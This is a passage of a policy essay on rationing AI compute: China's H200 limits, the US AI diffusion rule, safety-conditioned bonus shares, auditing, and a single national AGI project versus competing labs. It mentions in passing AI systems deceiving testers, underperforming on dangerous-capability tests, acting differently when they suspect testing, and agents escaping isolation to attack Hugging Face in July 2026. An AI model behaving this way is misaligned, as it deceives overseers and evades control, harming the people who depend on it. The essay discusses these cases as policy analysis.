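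The sceptic could add that the government designed the network to expand computing power and keep it in use. Provinces want their data centres full, and a quota would require them to leave some capacity unused. Responsibility is also divided among the planning agency, the industry ministry, the National Data Administration and a party commission, and the scheduling authority that might coordinate them doesn't exist yet.

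The favourable view of China's allocation system rests mainly on its handling of H200 chips. Beijing appears to have limited some of the country's richest companies to about a tenth of the H200s their American licences allowed, even though they were desperate for chips. It did this without a new law or an auction, and no company is known to have challenged the limit in court. Few governments could do the same. Some chips did leak through intermediaries, but the sources describe the quantities as small.

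Limits on new chips would also take hold quickly. If capacity grows 2.5-fold in a year, three fifths of the capacity at the end of the year is new. A government that controls imports and SMIC's output could therefore decide who holds most of the country's computing power within about a year, even if it left the older machines where they were. This would be easier still if state companies ran the new data centres.

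The favourable reading is more convincing on whether China could divide an allowance among a few large firms, but the sceptical one is more convincing on whether it could stay within that allowance. Beijing could probably give ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek fixed shares within months and make them accept those shares. Capping the total use of chips already spread across hundreds of data centres would take meters and inspectors that the monitoring platform doesn't supply. Foreign governments would also want to check the count themselves, but China has not offered them access to the platform, which People's Daily describes as a tool for scheduling and planning.

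## Compute in return for security and safety commitments

Chinese officials ration Nvidia's H200 chips without publishing any criteria. In January 2025 the United States tried to ration AI chip exports under published conditions. Under this AI diffusion rule, a foreign company that proved its data centres were secure could get far more chips than others in its country. The rule did not allocate chips within the United States, but it is still the nearest precedent for a government offering computing power in return for commitments it can check.

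### The AI diffusion rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs American export controls, issued the rule a week before President Biden left office. The United States and 18 allies, including Britain, Japan and South Korea, could buy chips almost freely. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could buy practically none. Every other country, from India and Poland to the Gulf states, could buy only a limited number.

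BIS measured the ceiling in "total processing performance", a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it handles. An H100 scores about 989 × 16, or 15,800. Each country could install 790 million units between 2025 and 2027, according to the copy of the text in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, converts this into 49,901 H100-equivalents, which would cost roughly $1.25 billion. A government that gave Washington security assurances could get a ceiling up to twice as high.

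India therefore had the same ceiling as Malta. BIS softened this by exempting small orders. Any company outside the embargoed countries could receive 26.9 million units a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence, and those chips didn't count towards its country's total. A country with 100 such buyers could have imported 170,000 chips a year this way, more than three times its three-year ceiling. Exemptions weakened the American oil quota in a similar way. A state bound by a treaty would have to count small users' chips too, even if it excused those users from paperwork.

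The exemption's rule for counting shipments is worth copying. BIS added up everything a parent company received, whoever shipped it, so a large buyer couldn't multiply its allowance by setting up subsidiaries.

### Serving applicants in order

The clause on country ceilings has no method for choosing among applicants. BIS would normally have approved licences for a country until they totalled 790 million units, then denied the rest. In effect, the allowance would have been allocated first come, first served.

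Suppose a telephone company in a country with the basic ceiling got a licence for 20,000 H100s in January and a state-backed laboratory got one for 25,000 in March. A national research centre that asked for 6,000 in June would find only 4,901 left, however good its plans were. It could buy up to 1,700 a year under the exemption for small orders, but would otherwise have to wait until after 2027, when a new ceiling might apply.

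The clause did not limit how much of the ceiling one buyer could take. BIS also planned to publish a running total for each country, which would have helped buyers plan but let them see when to rush their purchases.

A domestic compute office that served applicants in the order they applied would need to cap each request. It could also ask each applicant to show that it had chips installed and ready to use, which would discourage speculative applications like those the FCC's lotteries attracted.

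### The status that lifted the ceiling

BIS wanted large buyers to apply to become "validated end users", which would no longer need a licence for each purchase once officials had checked their security. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) illustrates the benefit with an imaginary firm, ABC. Every chip ABC buys under a licence counts against its host country's ceiling until ABC becomes a validated end user and gets its own allocation.

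According to the law firm Hughes Hubbard & Reed, a validated company's own allocation rose from 633 million units in early 2025 to just over 5 billion by 2027. That is an increase from about 40,000 to 320,000 H100-equivalents. One validated company could have ended up with more than six times the amount shared by all the unvalidated buyers in its country. But BIS set these allocations about a year behind the clusters it expected frontier developers to use, so good security would not have let a foreign company catch up with the leaders.

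In return, a company had to meet the US government's strict FedRAMP High standard for cloud security, vet its staff, secure its supply chain and report its chip installations twice a year. BIS could audit it. According to Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Establishes Export Control Framework* (2025), the company also couldn't train the most advanced kinds of model outside the allied countries without permission. The Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy had to review the application.

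American cloud companies could get a broader version of the status, which let them build data centres in most of the world. They had to keep at least half their AI computing power in the United States. They could put no more than a quarter outside the United States and its 18 allies, and no more than 7 per cent in any one country in the middle group. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) calls this location requirement unprecedented in American export regulation.

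The rule took effect in January 2025, but the government dropped it before companies had to comply, so nobody knows how many would have qualified. The best evidence that such a bargain can work is an earlier deal with G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates. Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI’s Global Spread* (2025) describes how G42 divested from Chinese firms, removed Huawei equipment and formed a partnership with Microsoft to get access to Nvidia chips. The negotiations took months and involved one company with much to gain, but they show that a firm will rebuild part of its business to obtain compute when it has no comparable supplier elsewhere.

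BIS could give ABC more chips without taking any from its neighbours, because the United States had set the ceiling itself and could exempt whomever it chose. Under a national compute allowance, every extra chip-hour for a secure developer would have to come from someone else, so developers would fight much harder over who met the conditions.

### Withdrawal, and a draft in 2026

Chip companies attacked the diffusion rule at once. Nvidia called it "unprecedented and misguided", and the Semiconductor Industry Association complained that officials had rushed it out, according to Export Compliance Daily's *US Officials Defend New AI Chip Controls, Say Trump Could Make Changes* (2025). Officials replied that they had consulted industry for months and that waiting would have let buyers stockpile. Industry critics also argued that the ceilings would push countries towards Chinese suppliers. The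 Biden administration thought China had too few good chips to export many, the Carnegie Endowment reports.

In May 2025, days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told its staff not to enforce it. BIS promised a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). In January 2026 BIS adopted a narrower scheme, in which officials consider licences to sell H200-class chips to China case by case if the sale meets set conditions.

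Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules* reports that in March the Commerce Department confirmed it was working on wider export rules for AI chips but denied it was bringing back the diffusion rule. The article emphasizes that the diffusion rule never required buyers to invest in American AI infrastructure. In April the law firm Simpson Thacher (2026) told clients that the department still had not released a worldwide framework to replace the diffusion rule. The department's November 2026 rule on computing power that Chinese firms rent abroad set no country ceilings.

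### Attaching conditions to a domestic share

A state dividing its own allowance could set a minimum requirement for receiving compute. In the running example, the country has 100,000 H100-equivalents, of which 15,000 go to defence and 5,000 to universities. Suppose a developer, Lab A, holds 30,000 of the other 80,000 and would lose them all if it failed a security inspection. At a scarcity rent of $3 an hour, each chip is worth $26,280 a year to its holder, so losing the chips would cost Lab A about $790 million a year and stop its training. Officials would hesitate to impose that penalty for anything short of a disaster. The requirement would also give Lab A no reason to do better than the minimum.

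A state could instead require developers to spend part of their compute on safety research. At 10 per cent, A would have to set aside 3,000 chips. OpenAI's experience suggests that vague promises of this kind are worth little. In July 2023 it pledged 20 per cent of the compute it had secured by then to a team working on the control of very capable AI. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing unnamed people, that the team never received close to that amount. A compute office could count the hours spent on each project, but it would struggle to decide which projects were safety research, because work that makes a model follow instructions reliably also makes it easier to sell. The office could avoid having to decide by making A give the hours to outside researchers, who would choose the projects.

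The office could also release compute in stages. A training run of 10²⁷ FLOP takes about 13 months on 30,000 chips. The office could divide the hours into four parts and have outside testers examine the partly trained model before releasing each new part. If the chips stood idle for two weeks during each check, A would lose about 10 million chip-hours each time, worth $50 million at the $5 market price. Testers could reduce the loss by working while training continued and stopping the run only if they found a problem.

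A partly trained model may not show what it will be able to do, and developers add many abilities after the main run. So the office should also hold back the compute hours that A needs to run the finished model for customers. A can't earn back the cost of training without them, so it would have a strong reason to cooperate with testers before release.

### A bonus formula

A milder approach is to make only a bonus share of compute depend on the commitments. Similarly, the EU already withholds 20 per cent of some factories' free carbon permits if they ignore advice on energy efficiency. A threat to withhold part of a developer's share is more believable than a threat to withhold all of it, because the developer would survive a partial loss.

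Suppose the office guarantees Labs A, B and C 60,000 chips between them and keeps 20,000 for bonuses. It gives each lab a safety score between 0 and 1, and divides the bonus pool like this:

bonus = 20,000 × (guaranteed chips × score) ÷ (sum of guaranteed chips × score for all labs)

For A, this is 20,000 × 15,000 ÷ 41,000, or about 7,300 chips.

| Lab | Guaranteed chips | Score | Bonus | Total | Total if all scores were equal |
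|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30,000 | 0.5 | 7,317 | 37,317 | 40,000 |
| B | 20,000 | 0.9 | 8,780 | 28,780 | 26,667 |
| C | 10,000 | 0.8 | 3,902 | 13,902 | 13,333 |

A loses about 2,700 chips because of its low score, worth $70 million a year in scarcity rent. If A raised its score to 0.6 and the others' scores did not change, it would gain 865 chips, worth $23 million a year. It would be willing to spend up to that much on better safety, or on anything else that improved the score.

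This formula is seriously flawed because only relative scores count. If all three labs scored 0.1, they would still share the whole 20,000, and none would gain if they all doubled their scores. Each lab would also gain compute when a rival scored badly, so it would have reason to challenge the rival's results and keep what it learned about safety to itself.

A fixed bonus removes these problems. Each lab could earn a bonus of up to a third of its guaranteed share, in proportion to its score. A would get 5,000 bonus chips, B 6,000 and C 2,667, and the office would have 6,333 left to auction. If A could bid, it could make up for a bad score by buying chips, and a lab with a rich parent company might do that. Barring labs with low scores from the auction would make the condition a real limit on what they could train.

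### What an office could measure

The formula is useless without a meaningful score. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page statement about controls and audits inside AI companies. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official of CFIUS, the government committee that reviews foreign investment for security risks, criticizes the accord. When CFIUS allows a risky deal on conditions, the law requires those conditions to be effective, verifiable, and possible to monitor and enforce.

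The Accord fails this test. The companies wrote that they "believe" each of them "should" adopt four layers of controls and audits. The former official would strike out both words, because no one can show that a company broke a commitment worded that way. The only firm promise is to meet regularly to set standards. The critique adds that the Accord does not change the companies' commercial reasons to keep pushing ahead.

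A compute share could supply the missing incentive. The office might require a lab in writing to give its assigned auditor full access to its security logs by 1 March, and withhold the next quarter's bonus hours if it doesn't. A court could tell whether the lab had complied, and a regulator could enforce the penalty by declining to renew a FLOP budget.

| Basis for the condition | What the office could check | How a lab could comply without being safer |
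|---|---|---|
| The lab's own safety framework | Whether the lab followed it | Write weak promises, or rewrite them |
| Security of chips and model files | Access logs, staff vetting, attempted break-ins by hired testers | Prepare for announced inspections |
| Compute spent on safety research | Chip-hours by project | Relabel ordinary work |
| Outside audits | The report and the records behind it | Pick a lenient auditor |
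| Tests for dangerous abilities | Results on tests the office chose | Train the model to do badly on them |
| Embedded evaluators | Their reports, and any requests the lab refused | Keep sensitive discussions away from them |

Security commitments are the easiest to check, and most of BIS's conditions concerned them. A lab can hire a tester to try to break into its data centre, and the result is clear. But a perfectly guarded model can still be dangerous, so security alone would be a poor basis for a safety score.

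In a safety framework, a developer names the abilities that would call for stronger precautions and promises to take them, but it can later change those promises. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development without adequate safeguards. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This episode supports making compute shares conditional, because a pause that every domestic rival also had to make would put a lab at much less of a disadvantage. It also weighs against using each lab's own framework as the condition, because labs that made demanding promises could lose compute for breaking them, while labs that promised little would receive the bonus.

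The reliability of an audit may depend on who chooses and pays the auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, reports an experiment with 473 factories in Gujarat, India. The factories normally picked and paid the firms that measured their pollution, and those firms tended to report readings just under the legal limit. For about half of the factories, chosen at random, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to pass a factory that was breaking the limit, and the factories then polluted less.

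American states are beginning to deal with AI audits. California's approach includes a registry of auditors, and Illinois's includes a duty on developers to undergo audits. The registry helps an office find competent auditors, and the duty ensures that there is a report to read. The Gujarat experiment suggests that an office handing out compute would also need to assign the auditor, control the fee and recheck a sample of the work. Rechecking would be harder than in Gujarat, where instruments could measure smoke, because there is no agreed instrument for measuring whether a model is safe.

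Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a lab and can see problems between audits. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting them, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has long kept resident inspectors at nuclear power plants, and moves them after at most seven years so that they don't become too close to the staff. A compute office could copy both practices. It would also need to pay the evaluators itself, since a lab that can end their contract can influence what they report.

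### Scoring well without being safer

If a safety score is worth tens of millions of dollars, firms will put effort into raising it in ways that do nothing for safety. Volkswagen installed software in its diesel cars that detected official emissions tests and switched on the full pollution controls only during them. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. An AI model might also behave differently during a test without anyone planning it. Anthropic reported in 2025 that its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes wrote during safety tests that it thought it was being tested.

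The usual defence is to keep some tests secret and change them often, but this conflicts with telling labs the rules in advance. South Korea agreed its scoring weights with the teams beforehand and still faced a dispute when the formula eliminated the start-up with the best benchmark score. Secret tests would make it even harder for a losing lab to tell a fair result from a rigged one. A reasonable compromise is to publish the weights and the test topics but not the questions, and to let an independent body check disputed results.

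A smaller bonus would also help. If the pool were 5,000 chips instead of 20,000, A's gain from a tenth of a point would fall to about $6 million a year. That would still justify hiring a good security team, but might not justify building a special version of a model to fool testers.

### The cost of compliance

The diffusion rule would have been much easier for Microsoft to satisfy than for a new data-centre company in Malaysia. CSIS points out that established cloud companies already had most of the necessary procedures. Applicants in the middle group of countries also had to prove that they were cutting their dependence on Chinese equipment.

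Domestic conditions could have the same bias. Suppose compliance costs any lab $10 million a year. That is 1.3 per cent of the scarcity rent on A's 30,000 guaranteed chips, but 76 per cent of the rent on a start-up's 500 chips. This could make the start-up give up or sell itself to A. Strict conditions might thus leave a country with fewer independent developers.

The office could pay for audits from auction revenue and require much less of small users, as BIS did below 1,700 chips. A sharp threshold would give growing labs a reason to stay just under it, so the requirements should rise gradually with the size of the share. But a small company that wants enough compute for a frontier run should meet all the requirements, since its model could do as much harm as a large company's.

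### Conditions with other purposes

Security conditions can easily come to serve other aims. When BIS required American cloud companies to keep half of their computing power in the United States, it made theft harder but also kept investment there. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, defended the rule partly by arguing that it would stop AI infrastructure from moving offshore as chip and battery production had. Validated companies also had to follow American limits on investment abroad, according to Export Compliance Daily.

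Officials who control a domestic allowance would be more tempted to use it to pressure firms. In its February 2026 dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon could threaten the company's contracts but not its access to chips. If the law had allowed conditions on compute "in the interest of national security", the Pentagon could have pressed the compute office to cut Anthropic's share until the company dropped its limits on military use.

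The best protection is for the legislature to list the permitted subjects, such as security, dangerous abilities and incident reports, and leave the office to write the tests. Courts can enforce such a list. They struck down EPA's rules on refrigerant cylinders because Congress hadn't authorised them. But a lab that needs next quarter's compute hours may give in rather than sue. A law could reduce that pressure by letting the lab keep its current share until the court decides, at least when the dispute isn't about an immediate danger.

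### Labs that report problems

Suppose Lab B discovers and reports that one of its models has been deceiving the lab's testers, and the office lowers B's score from 0.9 to 0.8. Under the first formula, B loses 575 chips, worth about $15 million a year. A lab that tested less carefully would have missed the deception and kept its chips.

Ensuring that firms lose nothing by reporting an incident is cheaper than punishing concealment. If inspectors would find only one in five hidden incidents, the penalty would have to exceed $75 million for reporting to be the better financial choice. American aviation has protected pilots in this way since the 1970s. Those who promptly report an unintentional violation to a system that NASA runs can usually avoid a fine or suspension, though the protection doesn't cover crimes.

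A compute office could similarly leave a lab's score unchanged if the lab reports an incident within days and gives investigators full access. It could even raise the score of a lab that found a problem its inspectors had missed. These rules should not oblige the office to let a dangerous model run. The office could let B keep its whole bonus for other work but refuse any hours for the deceptive model until testers were satisfied that B had fixed it.

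## One national AI project or several competing labs

An office that attaches conditions to compute shares has to inspect several developers and sometimes fight them in court. A government could avoid much of this by giving all the training compute to one project. Several writers have proposed or analysed such a project for the United States, though none started from a national cap. Most have in mind a project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at every kind of mental work, or superintelligence, which would go far beyond that.

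### The proposals

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote the best-known account of a single national project. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), he predicted some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expected the leading labs to merge "voluntarily" (his scare quotes), perhaps in a joint venture with cloud companies that would deal with the Pentagon much as Boeing does. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would spend trillions on chips and power. Once the most dangerous period had passed, the companies could develop civilian uses privately, as Boeing built the 707 airliner on its experience with bombers. Aschenbrenner presents this mainly as a forecast. He thinks the government will step in whether or not anyone plans for it, so it would be better to start early.

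The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* begins its recommendations with a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The commission, which advises Congress, wanted multi-year contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and wanted the defence secretary to give DX, the Pentagon's top priority rating, to items across the AI industry. The recommendation covers several companies and doesn't require them to merge. A commissioner told Axios (2025) that the programme would work through contracts with AI companies and that the executive branch would choose its form. The plan could therefore leave several labs competing, despite its name. It would do little under a compute cap, because extra funding wouldn't raise the number of chips allowed. Giving a whole industry the top rating would also repeat the overuse of A-1 priority ratings in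 1941.

*AI 2027*, a fictional scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, follows a company called OpenBrain, whose rivals are three to nine months behind. In one ending, the AI deceives the government and kills everyone. In the "slowdown" ending, the United States centralises compute and combines its leading projects to give OpenBrain more resources. Outside researchers join the safety work, and the company switches to models whose written reasoning people can inspect. Because the merger happens alongside outside oversight and a technical change, the story gives little support to merging labs alone.

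A later variation, *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control* (2026), puts two competitors one month behind OpenBrain, because several companies were competing for the lead at the start of 2026. Merging such evenly matched labs would be harder, since each would have a good claim to lead the project and officials would have to judge whose methods to keep.

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, proposes a partnership of the US government, its allies and the leading Western companies. It would start with one pilot training run, then build a larger cluster every year or two if the earlier ones went well. Eventually it would absorb the remaining frontier projects. Belfield would not ban private frontier training, but chipmakers would sell their newest chips first, and perhaps only, to the partnership,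 which would pass them on to other users when the next generation arrived. He says this could reduce the number of frontier projects "from perhaps four projects to perhaps one".

In the note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), the research organisation Forethought concluded that centralising was "probably net bad" because it would concentrate power, but called this a very uncertain guess.

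### Racing

Merging competing labs would weaken their incentive to release models before they finish testing them. Forethought accepts this but expects the gain to be modest, because teams inside one project can race each other and regulation could slow several labs without merging them. Rivals also scrutinise each other's systems and publish safety research to look more responsible, which a single project would have less reason to do.

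The effect of a single national project on a race with China is less clear. Pooling American chips could lengthen the American lead, and a country far ahead can pause before the most dangerous step without being overtaken. Aschenbrenner wants to use part of the lead this way. But China might pool its own labs in response, perhaps more efficiently, and bureaucracy could slow the American project. Politicians who had promoted the project as a way to beat China would also find it hard to stop work while they were winning.

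An agreement that capped compute in both countries would weaken the case for merging labs to win the international race, since neither country could respond to the other by adding chips. The case for merging labs to slow domestic competition would remain, although the cap would intensify competition for shares of compute.

### Theft and single points of failure

Security is the better argument for one project. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), which examines how to secure one, claims that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier lab. Outsiders can't check this, but Belfield's assessment is consistent with it. RAND grades AI security from level 1 to 5, and in 2024 Belfield wrote that no company had reached level 3, the level that should stop most criminal gangs. Stopping a determined state takes level 4 or 5. At those levels, staff might have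 to work in windowless rooms without their phones, submit to intrusive vetting and ask permission to travel. Belfield doubts that any company would accept these conditions unless the government imposed them on its competitors too.

Having fewer targets could reduce the risk of model theft. Suppose thieves have a 20 per cent chance each year of stealing the main model from any one lab, independently of the others. With four labs, the chance that at least one loses its model in a given year is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59 per cent. With a single project guarded as well as each lab, it is 20 per cent.

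However, a single project would attract more determined thieves, and a successful theft would get them a better model. Forethought adds that a very large project could have as many staff and buildings to protect as the separate labs did. The original Manhattan Project was extremely secret, but Soviet spies, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs, still stole its designs. The government could achieve much of the benefit without a merger by requiring high security at three or four labs and helping them pay for it.

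In a single project, bad management or a wrong technical bet would set back the whole national effort, whereas with several labs another might succeed. Belfield compares his partnership with the F-35 fighter programme, which shared costs among allies but became notorious for overruns and delays.

### Power and outside checks

Aschenbrenner thinks a government project would be more accountable than private labs. He expects superintelligence to be a powerful weapon and doesn't want a chief executive or a non-profit board to command it. He says courts, elections and officers who refuse illegal orders have restrained governments for centuries, while the labs' special governance arrangements collapsed at their first test. He adds that Americans keep nuclear weapons in check without giving private companies their own arsenals. He suggests that the Senate confirm the project's senior officials,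 to avoid the secrecy of the Manhattan Project, which was hidden even from the vice president.

This argument is strong against unsupervised companies but weaker against labs that a regulator already inspects, because those labs are subject to the same courts and elections. Forethought worries more about losing the other labs, whose engineers have the skill and the motive to notice if a rival's model has a hidden loyalty to someone. Competition also makes companies sell their best systems widely, while a single project could keep its best systems for itself. The president could also follow a single project closely and might come to treat it as part of the administration.

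A charter could require the project to share access and publish its risk assessments. But officials could later abandon those rules, whereas a company that stops selling good products loses its customers. Forethought says it has seen no plan that explains what would make the project obey its checks once it had become very powerful, and nobody else in the debate has given a convincing explanation either.

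Belfield ranked a private project, a national project and an allied partnership on seven qualities. The table puts qualities with the same ranking in one row.

| Qualities | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy and safety | Allied | National | Private |
| Security | National | Allied | Private |
| Avoiding rivalry, keeping the peace and resisting misuse | Allied | Private | National |
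| Feasibility | Private | National | Allied |

If each of the seven qualities gives one point for first place, two for second and three for last, the allied partnership has the best score, with 10 points, and the private and national projects tie at 16. The ranks are Belfield's judgments, and several of the qualities overlap. The partnership also ranks last on feasibility, which could cancel its other advantages if allies never agreed to join. Belfield, who is sympathetic to a joint project, sees little difference between a purely national project and the companies, except on security.

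### How many developers can stay at the frontier

A cap can settle part of this argument by arithmetic. Let *T* be the compute that an allowance leaves for frontier training in a year, and *f* the compute one developer needs each year to stay at the frontier. Then:

largest possible number of frontier developers = *T* ÷ *f*, rounded down

Suppose staying at the frontier takes a final training run of 10²⁷ FLOP plus 1.5 × 10²⁷ for experiments and failed attempts. At about 3 × 10²² FLOP per H100 per year, *f* is roughly 80,000 H100-equivalents running all year. In the running example, developers share 80,000 of the country's 100,000 H100-equivalents. If 40 per cent of those go to training, *T* is 32,000, and even a single project could not stay at the frontier unless the government shut down AI services to free up compute.

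A larger allowance makes for a better comparison between real American labs. The most recent figures are estimates for the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts OpenAI at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, based on the company's disclosed power capacity, and Anthropic at probably more than 1 million. Epoch thinks these two and xAI together had fewer than 4 million, and that Google DeepMind used slightly under half of Google's total.

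The five largest owners of AI chips (Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle) held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch. That is about 14.2 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold. Subtracting Epoch's estimates for Microsoft (3.5 million), Amazon (2.5 million), Meta (2.25 million) and Oracle (just over 1 million) leaves about 4.9 million for Google.

The table uses an invented national allowance of 1 million H100-equivalents. Developers again get 80 per cent of it and use 40 per cent of their share for training, so *T* is 320,000 and at most four developers can stay at the frontier. The allowance is far below what these five labs used at the end of 2025. The figures for Meta and xAI are assumptions.

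| Developer | Estimated use, end of 2025 (million H100-equivalents) | Share of the five labs' use | Training chips under allocation by past use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 2.3 | 34% | 110,000 |
| OpenAI | 1.7 | 25% | 81,000 |
| Meta | 1.1 (assumed) | 16% | 53,000 |
| Anthropic | 1.0 | 15% | 48,000 |
| xAI | 0.6 (assumed) | 9% | 29,000 |

Only Google DeepMind and OpenAI would get the 80,000 they need, and OpenAI would have about 1,000 to spare. If Meta had used 1.3 million instead of 1.1 million, OpenAI would fall short. The estimates are much too rough for a decision like that. They also convert different chips into one unit by their speed in an 8-bit format, although Epoch warns that each type has its own strengths and weaknesses. Anthropic relies heavily on chips that Google and Amazon designed, so a different conversion could change its share considerably.

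Economists often measure concentration by squaring each firm's share and adding the squares. Five equal firms score 5 × 0.2² = 0.20, and a monopoly scores 1.

| Rule | Concentration index | Developers with at least 80,000 training chips |
|---|---|---|
| Past use | 0.24 | 2 |
| Past use, and Meta buys xAI's share | 0.27 | 3 |
| Equal shares for five labs | 0.20 | 0 |
| Equal shares for four labs, one left out | 0.25 | 4 |
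| Two projects of equal size | 0.50 | 2 |
| One project | 1.00 | 1 |

Equal shares look the most competitive on the index but leave the country with no frontier developer. When Meta buys xAI's share, the index rises, but a third lab reaches the frontier. A government should therefore count how many developers have enough compute for a frontier run before it looks at the index, and it should let small holders sell or merge. In an auction, however, the leading lab might bid to keep a rival below 80,000.

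The index also doesn't measure how much firms depend on one another. Epoch notes that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. If officials allocated compute by ownership, the five big owners and xAI would hold everything and the index would be 0.22, lower than if officials allocated it by past use. OpenAI would then have to rent from companies such as Microsoft and Oracle, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. Google, a direct competitor, could refuse to renew Anthropic's lease.

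A single project with all 320,000 chips could finish a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in about five weeks, while a lab with 80,000 would take nearly five months. The faster run would give a foreign government much less time to notice a breach of the agreement and respond. But inspectors would have only one developer to watch, and Belfield thinks a joint project could become the main place for checks like those in arms-control treaties.

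The maximum number of developers also depends on how *f* changes. *AI 2027*'s first big model takes 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP for its training run alone, which would cut the maximum from four to two. Belfield projected in 2024 that a frontier run might reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030, about twenty times the yearly training compute in this example. A cap well below that level would constrain every developer, including a single national project.

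### When labs agree to slow down

Labs could try to limit their own compute without a government project. In July 2026 about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, cited the attack when he called on labs to slow down. The heads of OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, supported him the same day. Anthropic did not need its competitors' agreement to let outside evaluators work inside the company, but Amodei's next step would be an agreement among labs in democratic countries to set safety checkpoints and possibly limit the compute they use for training.

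Lawyers at the American firm Holland & Knight explained in 2026 why an agreement between competing labs to slow down together could be illegal. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harms, but they condemn a bare agreement between competitors to produce less without considering any justification. They could see a promise to slow down as an agreement of this kind. A joint investment in safety research would be easier to defend if each lab still set its own timetable.

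A safety motive may not protect an agreement between competing labs from antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, although the society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court held that Congress had already decided in favour of competition, so the society couldn't defend the ban by arguing that competition was dangerous.

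Private agreements among labs to limit compute also give good reason for suspicion. If labs agreed to hold the country to 100,000 H100-equivalents, they and the chip owners would share about $2.6 billion a year in scarcity rent at the prices in the running example. Customers would pay the same prices as under a treaty cap, but no legislature would have voted for the limit. A cartel could use the same safety arguments as a sincere group of labs, and a court would struggle to tell the two apart.

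Amodei wrote that some kinds of coordination would need government mediation or waivers of antitrust law. Congress has already given joint research ventures some protection. Courts fully weigh the benefits and harms of ventures that register with the government, and registered ventures that lose an antitrust case pay single instead of triple damages. Holland & Knight thinks this protection would cover only part of a slowdown agreement, and that companies may need the government's involvement or a new law.

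If Congress set the cap, the labs would be obeying a law instead of making a deal with one another. But the government would have to choose its level and divide the allowance. Antitrust law therefore gives labs that want a common limit a reason to ask for state control.

### How a cap could draw the state in

Aschenbrenner expected frightening demonstrations of AI to push Washington into a national project. After the Hugging Face attack, President Trump instead obtained a voluntary accord from six companies. In October he put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force". Having an intelligence chief run it suggests a focus on security, but the force is a coordinating office and does not merge the labs. The Genesis Mission also leaves them independent.

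A cap could move the state towards a national project without anyone deciding to nationalise AI. Suppose Congress divides the hypothetical allowance of 1 million H100-equivalents and leaves the four largest labs with 80,000 training chips each. The compute office already has inspectors in their data centres and knows what each lab is training. If a new agreement then halves the allowance, *T* falls to 160,000 and only two labs can continue. After another halving, only one can. At each cut the office has to decide which labs to drop, and investors in those labs will ask to be bought out. The last lab will depend on the state for its chips, and the state will depend on the lab for its most capable AI. That arrangement would be close to a national project, even if the lab were still privately owned.

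The treaty could speed this up. The government would be responsible to other countries for every training run, so it would have a strong reason to approve runs in advance and have its own staff supervise them. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows that a government may try to override a company's limits on how customers use its models.

Shrinking the allowance wouldn't always reduce the number of labs, however. Negotiators might cut it only to match a fall in the compute needed for a given level of capability, as algorithms improve. If both fall to a third in a year, *T* ÷ *f* stays at four. But this works only if all four labs have the better algorithms. If one lab discovers them and keeps them secret, the other three could drop out after the cut. A government that wanted several labs to survive would have to require some sharing of algorithms, which would make theft easier, or delay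 the cuts until the methods had spread.

### Shared training, separate services

A government could centralise AI training and leave the sale of AI services competitive, because the two have different cost structures. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* that training a model costs the same however many people use it, while the cost of running it grows with the number of users. They project that a leading training run will cost about $6.6 billion in 2028, compared with $0.5 billion in 2025. Five labs that each train a similar model pay this fixed cost five times and, under a cap, use five times as much of the national allowance as one lab would.

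In a shared consortium, the labs would train one large model together and then compete to adapt and sell it. Belfield would let licensed companies or public agencies offer the model in each member country. He compares this to a central plant that enriches uranium and ships it to power stations under supervision. Inspectors would check that licence holders didn't copy the model or train it to do something dangerous. Forethought suggests a similar market, in which many companies would fine-tune the project's models and compete for customers.

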